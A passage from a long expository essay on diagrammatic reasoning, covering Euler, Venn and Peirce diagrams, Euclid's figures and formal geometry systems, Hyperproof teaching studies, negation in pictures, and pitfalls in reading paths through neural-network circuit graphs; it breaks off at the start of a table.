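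This error is harder to catch than ordinary over-specificity. Someone using printer tables can draw several that fit the premises and discard any details that differ between them. Comparing drawings doesn't help with Euler circles, because every arrangement that fits the premises has the unwanted region. People who use Euler circles also infer that a situation is impossible if they can't draw it, which would wrongly rule out the four people above.

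Helly's theorem also limits how far the result of Stapleton and colleagues applies to actual drawings. Their theorem treats an Euler diagram as a list of labels and zones, whether or not anyone can draw it. Under their convention, "Nobody speaks all four languages" corresponds to a list with 15 of the 16 possible zones. Those 15 include all four triple overlaps, so a drawing with circles would also have the sixteenth zone. A reader could observe everything that follows from the list, but only in a diagram that cannot be drawn with circles.

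Irregular blobs avoid this problem but, according to the encyclopedia, lead to a similar one with networks that cannot be drawn without crossing lines. The smallest complete network of this kind has five points, each joined to all the others. An equivalent example with classes has five teams with no members in common and ten committees, one for each pair of teams. Each committee has one member from each of its two teams, and nobody sits on two committees, so twenty people are enough. If each team and each committee is drawn as a single connected blob, at least two blobs that should be separate must overlap. The feature table can represent both the teams and the languages because its cells can be filled in independently.

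### Reading a path through a circuit graph

In a node-and-arrow graph, an arrow from A to B and another from B to C form a path from A to C. In a building schedule, where an arrow means "must finish before", such a path gives a real free ride. If the foundations must finish before the walls, and the walls before the roof, then the foundations must finish before the roof. A reader of a circuit graph can easily treat a path the same way and conclude that A affects C.

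A three-unit network shows how that can go wrong. The activity of B is 1 + A, and C is on whenever B is at least 1. In a normal run, A is 1.

| Run | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1 | 2 | on |
| A set to zero | 0 | 1 | on |
| B set to zero | 1 | 0 | off |

Removing A changes B, and removing B turns C off, so the arrows from A to B and from B to C both pass an ablation test. But removing A leaves C on, so the free ride "A affects C" is false even though both arrows are correct. Arrows from A to B and from B to C always form a path from A to C, but the effects of removal do not always carry over in this way.

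Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactual dependence, in which one thing would have been different if another had been, is generally not transitive in neural networks. He argues that this makes causal graphs harder to construct and interpret.

What a reader can conclude from a chain of arrows depends on what the arrows mean. In an attribution graph they show contributions to a feature's input, and contributions can be followed along a chain. A supplies half of B's activity, so in that sense it also supplies half of what reaches C. But it would be wrong to conclude that C depends on A, because C received twice what it needed. The graph shows the shares of the input, but the reader would also have to know C's threshold to tell whether any share was necessary.

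Real features usually have graded activity, so removing A would often weaken C a little rather than leave it unchanged. But the model's most likely next word either changes or doesn't, so a path that ends there can mislead in this way. Pruning doesn't prevent this, because it counts influence through chains of arrows, and A's large share would probably keep it in the graph.

Two paths can also cancel each other out. Suppose A also feeds a unit D, whose activity equals A's, and C now receives B minus D. The input to C is 1 both in the normal run (2 − 1) and with A removed (1 − 0). A reader can detect this by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who only follows the arrows would see two routes from A to C and might think the connection was especially strong.

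There is some evidence that people find it hard to stop using a drawing's geometry. Shimojima and Katagiri (2013), in *An Eye‐Tracking Study of Exploitations of Spatial Constraints in Diagrammatic Reasoning*, recorded people's eye movements as they used simple position diagrams to solve problems such as "if A is above B and B is above C". Participants were able to exploit the spatial constraints even when the rule for reading the diagram went against their preferences or the strategy was partly harmful. The transitive conclusion was correct in those problems, and readers of circuit graphs are mostly specialists, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to rely on a warning in the caption. A researcher who wants to claim that A affects C should remove A and measure C, even if separate tests have already supported every arrow between them.

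## Generality: how one figure can stand for every case

A reader who follows a path of arrows can reach a conclusion that is false of the network drawn. A conclusion can also be true of the thing drawn but false of other cases the drawing is meant to cover. Geometers have faced this second risk for more than two thousand years, because a proof about all triangles usually comes with a figure of one.

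Berkeley denied that anyone could imagine a triangle without particular angles, but he thought people could attend to the figure as a triangle and ignore the size of its angles. That seems right but incomplete, because proofs do use some of the properties a figure shows, and his answer gives no rule for telling which ones they may use.

### Exact and co-exact properties

The philosopher Ken Manders found that Euclid followed such a rule in the *Elements* (about 300 BC). *The Euclidean Diagram* (written in 1995, published in 2008) distinguishes exact from co-exact properties. An exact property, such as the equality of two angles, can disappear with the slightest change to the figure, while a co-exact property survives a range of small changes. Co-exact properties mostly concern how the lines divide the page and which regions lie inside others. If the pencil slips by a millimetre, two equal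 angles are no longer equal, but a small angle inside a much larger one is still inside it.

Manders observed that Euclid reads only co-exact properties off the figure. Equalities have to come from the text, as assumptions or as results of earlier steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Proposition 16 of Book I. Take a triangle ABC and continue the side BC past C to a point D. The proposition states that the outer angle ACD is greater than the angle at A (and also greater than the angle at B). The proof for A goes as follows:

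1. Mark the midpoint E of AC.
2. Draw a line from B through E and continue it to F, so that EF is as long as BE. Join F to C.
3. In triangles ABE and CFE, AE equals CE and BE equals FE. The angles at E are equal too, because they are opposite angles where two lines cross.
4. The two triangles therefore match, and angle BAE equals angle ECF.
5. Angle ACD is greater than angle ACF.
6. BAE is the triangle's angle at A, and ECF is the same angle as ACF. So ACD is greater than the angle at A.

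Only step 5 relies on the figure. The text never proves that the line CF runs between CA and CD, but the reader can see that it does. A careless drawing might show the exact equality in step 4 inaccurately, but that doesn't matter because the text proves it.

Step 5 is also safe for every triangle on a flat page. Since E is the midpoint of both AC and BF, the points A, B, C and F form a parallelogram. F is therefore level with A, and further along in the direction of D. The line from C to F always leans further towards D than CA does, without reaching CD. (Euclid had not yet dealt with parallels at this point in the book, so he could not have argued this way.)

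On a globe, step 5 can fail. If A is at the North Pole and B and C are on the equator, 120 degrees of longitude apart, the angle at A is 120 degrees but the outer angle at C is only 90, so the proposition is false. The first four steps still work, but F ends up south of the equator and angle ACF is 120 degrees, too large to fit inside ACD. The figure on the page is a good guide to all flat triangles, but a reader can't tell from looking at it that it applies only to flat ones.

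Manders explains Euclid's restraint by noting that people can usually agree on co-exact properties. Two readers will agree that one angle contains another, but they could argue indefinitely over whether two separate angles are exactly equal. Some of Euclid's figures would also be useless if the proofs relied on their exact properties. To prove that two circles cannot cross at more than two points, he supposes that they do, so at least one of the curves in his figure cannot be a true circle.

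*On diagrams accompanying reductio ad absurdum proofs in Euclid’s Elements book I* (Błaszczyk and Petiurenko, 2022) questions the distinction with a model of geometry that respects straight lines and equal angles but violates Euclid's parallel postulate. The postulate requires two lines to meet if they lean towards each other at all, so whether they meet can depend on a tiny difference in angle, and the meeting point may be far off the page. In such cases the figure cannot settle whether the lines cross, even though crossing looks like a co-exact matter.

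### When a construction changes the case

All triangles begin with the same arrangement of three sides around one region. A construction can make their arrangements differ, such as dropping a perpendicular from one corner to the line through the opposite side.

Suppose that side lies along a ruler from 0 to 4, and the third corner is 3 units above the ruler. If that corner is above the 1, the triangle is acute and the perpendicular falls inside it. It cuts the triangle into two right-angled triangles with areas of 1.5 and 4.5, which add up to the correct total of 6.

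If the corner moves until it is above the 5, the triangle becomes obtuse and the perpendicular lands outside it. The two right-angled triangles now have areas of 7.5 and 1.5. The area of the original triangle is still 6, but this is now their difference, and adding them gives 9.

Someone who proves the usual area formula from the first figure will add the areas of the two parts. Manders's distinction alone doesn't rule this step out, because the perpendicular's position inside the triangle is a co-exact property of the figure. The formula is true of both triangles, but the proof covers only those whose perpendicular falls inside. Treating obtuse triangles separately isn't enough, because the cases that matter depend on where the construction puts the perpendicular, and it also falls inside when the obtuse angle is at the top.

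Manders argues that a proof must branch into cases when a construction makes the figure unrepresentative. Euclid often proves one case and leaves the others to the reader. A formal system can't rely on the reader to supply them, so it needs a rule for finding the cases or for making them unnecessary.

### Drawing every case, or reading less from one

*A Diagrammatic Formal System for Euclidean Geometry* (Miller, 2001) presents a system called FG, in which each construction step produces a drawing for every arrangement that could result. A conclusion is general only if it holds in all of them. In the area proof, the foot of the perpendicular could be between the ends of the side, at either end, or beyond either end, so the proof has to work in at least five drawings.

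In FG, only the arrangement of points and lines carries meaning, along with matching marks that show which segments or angles are equal. Lines don't have to be straight, and two drawings count as the same if one can be stretched into the other. A computer program can therefore list the possible arrangements, but extending a single line can produce exponentially many new cases. Some of these are impossible with straight lines, and checking for this is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast.

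The number of cases varies from proof to proof. Proposition 16 needs no branching in FG if the sides of the first triangle extend to the edge of the drawing. Proposition 2 of Book I needs a lot of branching, because its construction includes two circles and each point could be inside, on or outside each circle.

John Mumma designed a rival system, Eu, that keeps a single figure with straight lines and states equalities in sentences beside it. The prover first constructs the figure, then follows stricter rules to determine which of its relations hold generally. For Proposition 16, these rules let the prover extract the part of the figure in which CF lies between CA and CD, and conclude that angle ACF is smaller than angle ACD. For Proposition 2, the prover can ignore the positions that the points and circles might take.

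This is closer to how people read Euclid, but the rules are hard to get right. Miller (2012), in *On the Inconsistency of Mumma's Eu*, showed that Eu as first published leads to a contradiction. The system lets the prover exchange figures it treats as equivalent. In one of Miller's examples, two equivalent figures contain the same short segment, but the segment, when extended, meets another line differently in each. The prover can therefore derive two incompatible results from one starting figure. If Eu counted those two figures as different, the same problem would arise with some later construction. Miller attributes the problem to Eu's inability to branch into cases.

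The same lack affects Pythagoras's theorem. Euclid's figure has a square on each side of a right-angled triangle. Depending on the relative lengths of the triangle's two shorter sides, one corner of the largest square lies on the line extending a side of another square, or to the left or right of that line. The theorem doesn't depend on the corner's position, but an Eu diagram has to show one of the three. By Miller's account, the early version of Eu could at best prove the theorem for a figure that already had its squares. Euclid's next proof, however, applies the theorem to a triangle without any.

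Mumma (2019) replied with remedies for these problems in *The Eu Approach to Formalizing Euclid*. Miller's contradiction is a decisive objection to the original rules, but it doesn't rule out that a different set could work.

One can write the rules out in full without a figure. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) does this in LeanEuclid, a collection of computer-checkable geometry based on a system called E, which Jeremy Avigad and colleagues published in 2009. E turns what a reader would take from the figure into ordinary logical rules about points, lines and circles, and a program applies them wherever Euclid's text relies on the drawing. This was enough to formalise all 48 theorems and proofs in Book I, including Pythagoras's theorem. So at least for that book, the steps that depend on seeing the figure have an exact logical counterpart.

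### Why "some" needs a mark of its own

Generality takes another form in logic diagrams, which have to express "every" and "some". Euler circles easily show "Every A is B" by putting circle A inside circle B. But "Some A is B" means that at least one thing is both A and B, and overlapping circles can't show this if regions may be empty.

Euler eventually added a mark for regions that have members, and the logician Charles Peirce later used an x. The premises "No A is B" and "Some C is A" can be drawn as three overlapping circles, with the whole overlap of A and B shaded to show that it is empty. The x for the second premise must then go in the part of the overlap of C and A that is outside B, because the rest is shaded. This gives the valid conclusion "Some C is not B" as a free ride. Euler needed three drawings for the same premises when he used circles alone.

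The x stands for an individual without identifying it. Spider diagrams develop this idea. A spider is a dot, or several dots joined by lines, that stands for one individual in one of the regions where it has a dot. Separate spiders stand for different individuals, and a shaded region has no members besides those the spiders represent.

A spider diagram can show that exactly two models have function F1 without showing which two, which Shimojima's printer table could not do. A circle represents the models with F1. Two unlabelled dots inside it mean that there are at least two such models, and shading in the rest of the circle means that there are no more.

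### Which mark to read first

A further difficulty arises when "every" and "some" occur together. Egg, Koller and Niehren (2001) use the sentence "Every linguist attends a workshop", which has two meanings. If x ranges over linguists and y over workshops, these are

∀x ∃y (x attends y) and ∃y ∀x (x attends y),

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The first allows each linguist to attend a different workshop. The second requires one workshop that they all attend. If Ada attends only the logic workshop and Ben only the one on statistics, the first is true and the second is false.

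The formulas differ only in the order of their opening symbols. English doesn't always fix that order, as the original sentence shows, but a formula does, because its symbols come in a line. A drawing shows all its marks at once, so a reader may start with any of them.

Constraint diagrams have this problem. Software designers can use them with the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of drawings for planning programs, to state conditions a program must meet. The diagrams combine the circles and dots with arrows for relations and an asterisk for "every".

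The diagram for the example about linguists has one circle for linguists and a separate one for workshops. An arrow labelled "attends" runs from an asterisk in the first circle to a dot in the second. In this notation an arrow leads to everything its source is related to, so the diagram also means that each linguist attends only one workshop. But it doesn't show whether they all attend the same one. If the reader interprets the asterisk first, the dot can be a different workshop for each linguist, but if the reader interprets the dot first, it is a single workshop that they all attend.

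Fish, Flower and Howse (2003) propose a solution in *A reading algorithm for constraint diagrams*. Their method produces a graph of which marks depend on others, then uses it to generate a set of possible reading trees. A reading tree specifies which marks to interpret before others. Once the user chooses a tree, an algorithm gives the diagram a single meaning. In the example, the tree only has to specify whether the asterisk or the dot comes first. If a larger diagram contains marks that don't affect each other, the tree can leave their order open.

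Fish, Flower and Howse later made the tree part of the notation in *The semantics of augmented constraint diagrams* (2005). They argued that any equally expressive notation would face the same problem if it built on Euler diagrams and marked "every" and "some" explicitly. Peirce's existential graphs instead fix the order by enclosing some marks within others.

Reading trees work, but Fish and Masthoff (2005), in *An experimental study into the default reading of constraint diagrams*, acknowledge that drawing one is a burden on the user. A default reading would usually make the tree unnecessary, although the user might still have to make a few choices. With either a tree or a default, the reader needs an instruction that the circles and arrows don't provide. Someone who doesn't know the default may read the diagram the other way without noticing the ambiguity.

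A figure can therefore be general only if its maker states which cases it covers and gives a rule for which of its properties hold in all of them. Euclid states the cases with the phrase "in any triangle", as long as everyone understands that the triangle is flat. Giving the rule can take a lot of work, as the formal systems show. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so anyone who wants to apply it to other prompts has to state which ones and give a rule for which of its properties hold in all of them.

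## Alternatives: drawing "one or the other" and partial knowledge

People often want to say that at least one of several alternatives is true without saying which. This is called disjunctive information. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, the logicians who designed the teaching program Hyperproof, argued in 1992 that diagrams are good at presenting many specific facts that all hold together, but much worse at presenting indefinite, negative or disjunctive information. *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning* (Bauer and Johnson-Laird, 1993) quotes their view.

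Alternatives are hard to draw because each mark adds a claim to those already in the drawing. If a cross on a floor plan means that there is a key in that room, crosses in the kitchen and the hall mean that there is a key in each. A drawing rules out every situation that any of its marks rules out, so adding marks cannot weaken its claim. "There is a key in the kitchen or the hall" is weaker than either claim alone, so adding crosses cannot express it.

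One solution logicians have tried is a mark that changes how the reader combines other marks, such as a line between the two crosses that means "at least one of these is right". Another is to draw two plans and tell the reader that at least one of them is right.

### One argument in five notations

If no abstainer drinks beer and some clerk is an abstainer, then some clerk does not drink beer. With A for abstainers, B for beer drinkers and C for clerks, the premises are "No A is B" and "Some C is A", and the conclusion is "Some C is not B".

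Euler needed three drawings for these premises. In all three, circles A and B are apart and C overlaps A. The premises don't determine how C relates to B, so C is clear of B in the first drawing, overlaps part of it in the second and contains all of it in the third. Euler thought the reader could see the conclusion in every drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a reader might conclude from the first that no C is B, or from the third that all B are C. Neither follows from the premises, so the reader has to compare the drawings and keep only what they have in common.

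Three is also a low count, because Euler didn't try to show whether every clerk is an abstainer or every abstainer a clerk. If each drawing had to show exactly which regions have members, and we assume that someone drinks beer, there would be 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases. There may or may not be abstainers who aren't clerks, there may or may not be clerks who are neither abstainers nor beer drinkers, and all, some but not all, or none of the beer drinkers may be clerks.

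Several nineteenth-century logicians tried to adapt Euler's circles to show uncertainty. *On the Origin of Venn Diagrams* (Moktefi and Lemanski, 2022) describes dashed circles as the most famous attempt. Friedrich Ueberweg used dotted lines where the relation between two classes was uncertain, for example to mark the part of C that may or may not lie outside A. But the dotted line still needs a position, so once the drawing includes B, the person drawing it must decide whether the dotted part of C crosses B. According to *Representing Uncertainty with Expanded Ueberweg Diagrams*, John Venn considered these attempts ineffectual. The paper argues that an expanded version of Ueberweg's method would meet Venn's expectations.

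In 1881, Venn complained that Euler's circles show how classes are actually related, and not "the imperfect knowledge of these relations which we may possess". He began instead with a primary diagram, in which three circles, A, B and C, overlap in every possible way and divide the page into eight regions. Shading a region marks it as empty, while an unshaded region may or may not have members. To draw "No A is B", one shades the two regions where A and B overlap, one inside C and one outside it. The other six stay unspecified, like a feature marked with a dash in a feature table.

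Venn diagrams can also show combinations of statements that Euler's circles cannot. "All A are B" and "No A is B" are both true if there are no As, but Euler's circle for A can't be both inside the circle for B and apart from it. In a Venn diagram of both statements, the whole of A is shaded, which correctly shows that nothing is A.

Shading can't express "some", however, and Venn never settled on a mark for it. The second premise of the argument shows why a single mark would not be enough. "Some C is A" means that the overlap of C and A has a member, but circle B cuts that overlap in two. The member may be inside B or outside it, so even a plain "some" statement contains an implicit "or" once there is a third circle.

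Peirce dealt with this about twenty years later. He used an x for a region that has members, an o for an empty region, and a line between marks to mean "or". For the second premise, he put an x in each part of the overlap of C and A and joined the two with a line. For the first premise, he put an o in each of the two regions that Venn would have shaded. One x now shares a region with an o, so that region is empty and the other x must be right. That x lies in C and outside B, which gives the conclusion. Someone who has already drawn "No A is B" needs only a single x, but someone who receives the premises in the other order needs the line.

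Peirce's line can also join an o to an x. If the o is in the part of A outside B and the x is in the overlap, the joined marks mean "All A are B or some A is B". Neither Euler nor Venn could express this in one diagram. The encyclopedia suggests that Peirce gave up shading because lines between shaded areas would be awkward to draw.

The new marks made some diagrams very hard to read. The encyclopedia's example offers two alternatives. Under the first, every A is B and at least one thing is both. Under the second, A and B share no members, and B has at least one. This gives four parts:

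- p: nothing is in A outside B.
- q: something is in both A and B.
- r: nothing is in both A and B.
- s: something is in B outside A.

The statement is (p and q) or (r and s). Peirce's lines mean "or", while separate groups of marks on the same page combine by "and", so he had to draw the equivalent

(p or r) and (p or s) and (q or r) and (q or s).

This takes four lines and eight marks within three regions. One of the lines is useless because it stands for "q or r", which is always true, as the overlap either has a member or doesn't. The reader has to decode all the lines and marks to recover a fairly simple statement. Peirce conceded that there was "a great complexity in the expression", and according to the encyclopedia, most of Euler's original idea about visualisation had been lost.

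Sun-Joo Shin tried to recover some of the clarity in two steps. The first system, Venn-I, returns to shading for empty regions and keeps Peirce's x, but its lines can join only x's. The two premises about clerks still fit in one diagram, with the overlap of A and B shaded and two x's linked, one in the shaded area. Shin's dissertation, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation*, showed that the rules of Venn-I yield every conclusion that follows and no others. But Venn-I cannot express an "or" between two "all" statements, or between an "all" and a "some".

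Venn-II adds a line between whole diagrams, meaning that at least one of them is right. The statement that took Peirce four lines now needs two small diagrams, each showing one complete alternative, joined by a single line. The first has the part of A outside B shaded and an x in the overlap. The second has the overlap shaded and an x in the part of B outside A.

| Notation | What it adds | The premises about A, B and C |
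| --- | --- | --- |
| Euler's circles | Containment for "all", separation for "no" | Three drawings |
| Venn | Every region kept, with shading for "empty" | First premise only |
| Peirce | x for "has members", o for "empty", a line for "or" between marks | One drawing |
| Venn-I | Shading again, with lines between x's only | One drawing |
| Venn-II | Lines between whole diagrams | One drawing |

Venn-II is equivalent to monadic predicate logic, the part of modern logic in which every predicate applies to one thing at a time, such as "is a clerk". Two classes A and B give four regions, and the truth of any statement about them in this logic depends only on which regions have members. So one can list the patterns in which the statement is true, draw each as a diagram with an x or shading in every region, and join the diagrams with lines. The list may be long, since three classes have eight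 regions and 2^8 = 256 patterns, although blank regions often let one diagram cover several patterns. Venn-II still can't represent relations, such as "attends", or probabilities, both of which Peirce had included among the things Venn's diagrams could not represent.

The encyclopedia calls Shin's diagram of the argument about A, B and C more natural to read than Peirce's. That seems plausible, because shading looks like a barrier and an o does not. But Shin kept Venn's overlapping circles, and in the experiments by Blake and colleagues, adding an ordinary Venn diagram to a text did not raise accuracy overall. Shin's diagram may still be unclear to an untrained reader, even if it is clear to a logician.

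### What it costs to list the cases

Suppose someone has n keys, each of which is either in the kitchen or in the hall. A sentence can describe this with n clauses, one for each key. Floor plans that show every key in a definite place need 2^n drawings, because each key can be in either room regardless of where the others are. For ten keys, that is ten clauses or 1,024 drawings. If each alternative is "one or the other, or both", it has three definite cases, so ten of them need 3^10 = 59,049 drawings.

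Linked marks avoid this growth. Ten pairs of crosses, each joined by a line, fit on one plan and express the same information as the ten clauses. But Peirce's diagram shows that links can be the longer notation when each alternative is a bundle of facts. With n bundles of two facts each, listing the cases takes n drawings, while rewriting them as links can take 2^n links. The best notation therefore depends on whether the maker knows many separate "ors" or has a few complete descriptions to choose from.

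A reader given ten clauses also has to work out what follows from them, which is hardest when the clauses mention the same things. A drawing that shows a few cases might save that work, even though "or" is supposed to be hard to draw.

### A diagram that helped and one that didn't

Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird, psychologists at Princeton, tested this with problems they called double disjunctions. In one of them, the first premise places Raphael in Tacoma or Julia in Atlanta, or both. The second places Julia in Atlanta or Paul in Philadelphia, or both. If we call the three claims R, J and P, the premises allow five situations: all three are true, only R and J, only J and P, only J, or only R and P. Julia is in Atlanta in the first four, and both men are in the cities named in the fifth, so the reader can conclude that either Julia is in Atlanta or both men are in those cities.

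Their prediction came from Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. In this theory, people reason by imagining a situation where the premises are true, drawing a conclusion from it, and then looking for another situation where the conclusion fails. They make mistakes because they find it hard to keep several situations in mind, so a diagram that sets out the alternatives should help.

The diagrams in the first experiment showed cities as ovals with people inside them. A square box between two ovals meant "or, or both", and a crossed circle meant "or, but not both". Participants drew correct conclusions in 28% of the problems with diagrams and 32% of those with sentences, so the diagrams didn't help. Bauer and Johnson-Laird suggest that the boxes were arbitrary symbols that readers still had to interpret. The drawing replaced the names in a sentence with pictures and the word "or" with a box.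 Readers could imagine Julia outside the Atlanta oval, but the drawing didn't show that possibility.

The diagram in the second experiment showed a path with gaps in it. Each gap stood for a city, and each person was a piece shaped to fit only the right gap. Participants had to complete the path across the drawing. If a premise allowed "both", they could insert either piece or both. If it ruled out "both", each piece had an attachment that blocked the other's gap. Julia appeared in both premises, so her piece was a barbell that filled two gaps at once. Participants had to imagine moving the pieces because the drawing was static.

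The participants were 48 undergraduates without training in formal logic, in four groups of 12. Two groups worked on problems about people and places, and two worked on equivalent problems about switches and lights. Within each pair, one group saw diagrams and the other read sentences. Everyone solved four problems after a practice problem.

| | Diagrams | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct conclusions | 74% | 46% |
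| Average time per problem | 99 seconds | 135 seconds |

Both differences were statistically reliable. The times include wrong answers, because too few people solved the harder problems from sentences for a separate comparison.

Participants also did better when the premises excluded "both" (76% against 45%). This fits the theory well, because with Julia in Atlanta in both premises, excluding "both" cuts the number of situations from five to two. Participants did worse when the second premise placed Julia in a different city, such as Seattle (54% against 67%). The number of situations explains this only in part. Changing the city raises the number from two to three when the premises exclude "both", but leaves it at five when they allow "both". Perhaps people found it harder to remember that Julia couldn't be in Atlanta and Seattle at once.

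The experiments give good evidence that a diagram can help with "or", but weaker evidence about why this one did. People who read sentences scored 32% in the first experiment and 46% in the second, so a direct comparison of the two kinds of diagram would be unreliable. The path also differed from the boxes in several ways, including showing what it would mean for someone not to be in a city and turning the problem into a puzzle with pieces that either fit or didn't. No problem had more than two "ors" or five situations, so the results don't show how well the method would work on larger problems.

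### Hyperproof and the students who gained from it

Hyperproof handles alternatives by combining pictures with sentences. One part of the screen shows blocks on a chessboard, and another lists sentences in logical notation. Every block is a cube, a tetrahedron or a dodecahedron, and is small, medium or large. Stenning, Cox and Oberlander (1995), in *Contrasting the cognitive effects of graphical and sentential logic teaching*, describe the symbols for blocks that the student knows only in part:

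- A paper bag of a given size stands for a block of that size and unknown shape.
- A cylinder with a badge stands for a block of the shape on the badge and unknown size.
- A cylinder with a question mark stands for a block of unknown shape and size.
- A block beside the board has an unknown location.

A bag covers three cases and a cylinder with a question mark covers nine, so three of these cylinders cover 9^3 = 729 cases. But these symbols can only leave a property completely open. If a student knows that a small block is a tetrahedron or a dodecahedron, a bag is too weak because it also allows a cube. The student has to draw two boards, one for each shape. If the student knows only that two blocks have the same shape, they have to draw three boards.

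Hyperproof has rules for managing the separate boards. The student uses Assume to set up a case and Close to discard one that contradicts the information given. With Exhaust, the student declares that the cases drawn cover all the possibilities, and the program checks whether they do. Merge then produces a board with whatever the cases have in common, and Inspect expresses this in a sentence. The structure of the proof therefore expresses the "or", and each board still shows facts that are true together.

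Stenning and his colleagues evaluated Hyperproof in introductory logic courses at Stanford (Cox, Stenning and Oberlander, 1994, *Graphical effects in learning logic*). A class of 22 first-year students used the program for a 12-week term. A later class of 13 learned from a traditional textbook and used a version of Hyperproof without the pictures, so that both classes had practice on a computer. The researchers could not assign students to the classes at random. Many students also dropped out, 8 of 30 from the Hyperproof class and 9 of 22 from the other.

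Before and after the course, students took a written test about blocks on a board and another based on the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. Part of the second test had puzzles with one or very few solutions, such as assigning six people to six offices when some smoke and others need quiet, where a table or diagram often helps. The researchers used scores on this part to divide each class into stronger and weaker diagrammers, although the test contained only words.

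In the Hyperproof class, the stronger and weaker diagrammers started with similar scores on the blocks test. By the end, the stronger ones had improved and scored significantly higher than the weaker ones, whose scores had fallen slightly. In the textbook class, the stronger diagrammers got worse and the weaker ones improved a little, so they finished with similar scores. The course's effect on scores depended significantly on the student's earlier strength (F(1, 26) = 9.45, p < 0.01).

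Hyperproof was not better overall. Both classes improved about equally on the office puzzles, and the textbook class improved more on questions about analysing verbal arguments. Cox and colleagues write in their summary that Hyperproof boosted students who had been weak on problems where diagrams help, but this refers to the students' methods. Their rough notes on the examination-style problems showed them moving closer to the methods a test guide recommended, while similar students in the textbook class moved further away. The weak Hyperproof students' scores on the blocks test did not rise.

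The results for the textbook class are less convincing than those for the Hyperproof class. Its stronger diagrammers started well ahead on the blocks test, and if some of that lead was luck, it would have shrunk anyway. The same effect can't explain why two groups that started level in the Hyperproof class moved apart. The decline in the textbook class came from questions about logical independence, where one has to show that the given facts leave a claim open. The natural way to do this is to construct one case in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, and Stenning and colleagues think textbook teaching may have discouraged this.

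The students' examination proofs suggest how the stronger diagrammers worked differently. *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning* (Oberlander, Cox and Stenning, 1996) compares two correct proofs about three adjacent blocks of unknown shape and size. The weaker diagrammer went through a flat list of fairly definite cases. The stronger one left more of the blocks undetermined and subdivided cases only as needed, so the proof was longer and took more time. Across the class, the stronger group's proofs also tended to be longer and more deeply nested, but the students varied so much that these differences were not statistically reliable.

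Leaving blocks undetermined can let a student rule out many cases at once. Suppose a student assumes only that the first of the three blocks is a cube and finds a contradiction. That removes 3 × 9 × 9 = 243 of the 729 definite cases, whereas a contradiction found after filling in all three blocks removes only one.

A later analysis of which rules students used, and in what order, fits this account. Oberlander, Stenning and Cox (1999), in *Hyperproof*, looked at the questions that began with undetermined blocks. About two-thirds of the stronger diagrammers' first steps were assumptions that left something open, compared with a third of the weaker group's. The weaker diagrammers made assumptions that left nothing open about twice as often as the stronger ones. On these questions they also never used Close, the rule for eliminating a case by showing that it leads to a contradiction.

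The students who gained most, the stronger diagrammers, more often moved information between the board and the sentences in both directions. The weaker ones moved into the picture sooner and stayed there longer. Oberlander and colleagues call the stronger group "translators" and contrast them with "artists", who prefer the visual side. The class had only 22 students, so the explanation is tentative, but it fits the design of the program. The board can leave each block's shape open, while a condition that connects two blocks has to stay in a sentence until the student is ready to split the problem into cases.

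## Negation: when a blank means "no" and when it means nothing

In Hyperproof, a student who knows only that a small block is not a cube has to draw two boards, one for each remaining shape. So "not", like "or", can require more than one drawing. Negation also causes a separate problem, because every drawing has blanks, and a reader may take a blank to mean "no" when the maker meant nothing by it.

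### The argument that pictures cannot express "not"

Someone could send a friend a photograph of an empty railway track at a station to report that no train is coming, but the friend might take it for a picture of the station. *Visual representation of negation* (Sato, Mineshima and Ueda, 2021) uses a similar example and connects it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, in his notebook on 26 November 1914, that a picture cannot be denied.

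Crane (2009), in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, argued that nobody can deny anything with a picture alone. To deny that an event happened as a painting shows it, one has to add something other than a picture, such as words. Mark Sainsbury had made the stronger claim in 2005 that a complete picture has no negation. Heck (2007), in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, applied the same idea to the mental maps people use to find their way, noting that no map is the negation of Heck's own map of Boston.

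In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, Grzankowski (2015) sets out the argument Crane and Sainsbury share. A proposition here is something true or false that a sentence can express.

1. If people cannot assert or deny a proposition by means of some kind of representation, then representations of that kind do not have propositions as their content.
2. People cannot assert or deny a proposition by means of a picture.
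3. So pictures do not have propositions as their content.

Grzankowski rejects the first premise. A language without a word for fifteen cannot express that there are fifteen coins on the table, but its other sentences still express propositions. Similarly, pictures might express many propositions but no negative ones.

People could agree that a squiggle in the corner of a picture means "this is not so", which seems to contradict the second premise. Crane and Sainsbury can reply that the squiggle would then express the "not", and the picture would still only depict. Grzankowski accepts this and grants that depiction alone cannot express "not". You can show that a thing isn't green by painting it red. But if that counted as depicting it as not green, the picture would also depict endlessly many other negative facts that no viewer has in mind. A picture also doesn't depict that there are no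 unicorns just because it contains none.

The endless list isn't a strong reason on its own, since a completed printer table also supports many valid conclusions that nobody has thought of. Over-specificity is a better reason. A thing that is red all over can't be green, but a thing that isn't green could be some colour other than red, so the painter has conveyed the negative fact only by adding a specific colour.

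The claim about whole pictures has a different explanation, which is that negating a picture usually produces an "or" statement. A map with 50 symbols is wrong if any one of them is wrong, so its negation is "this symbol is wrong, or that one is", and so on through all 50. In the French column for Ada and Ben, a circle for Ada and a blank for Ben describe one of four possible situations. The negation covers the other three, but a column of circles and blanks can describe only one. If the table had a row for Ada only, a circle and a blank would be each other's negation. Heck notes that one can presumably always combine two maps into one that makes the claims of both, but not into one that is right whenever either of them is.

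Grzankowski also tries to turn the argument around. Someone who holds up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and says "This is not how it was" seems to be denying the picture's content, which must then be something true or false. An opponent could answer that the speaker is only referring to the content, as one might refer to any object, and saying that it doesn't match what happened. In reply, Grzankowski considers someone who says "That's possible" about a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. It is hard to see what "that" could stand for except the proposition that the man jumps over the car.

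This reply is persuasive, but the coronation example also shows how little a bare "not" conveys. The speaker might mean that nobody wore red, that Napoleon crowned himself, or that none of it happened. A mark for "not" is useful only if the reader can tell which part of the drawing it applies to.

### What a missing mark can mean

Suppose a railway signaller wants to record that there is no train in section 4 of a line.

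| What the maker does | Example | What a reader may conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
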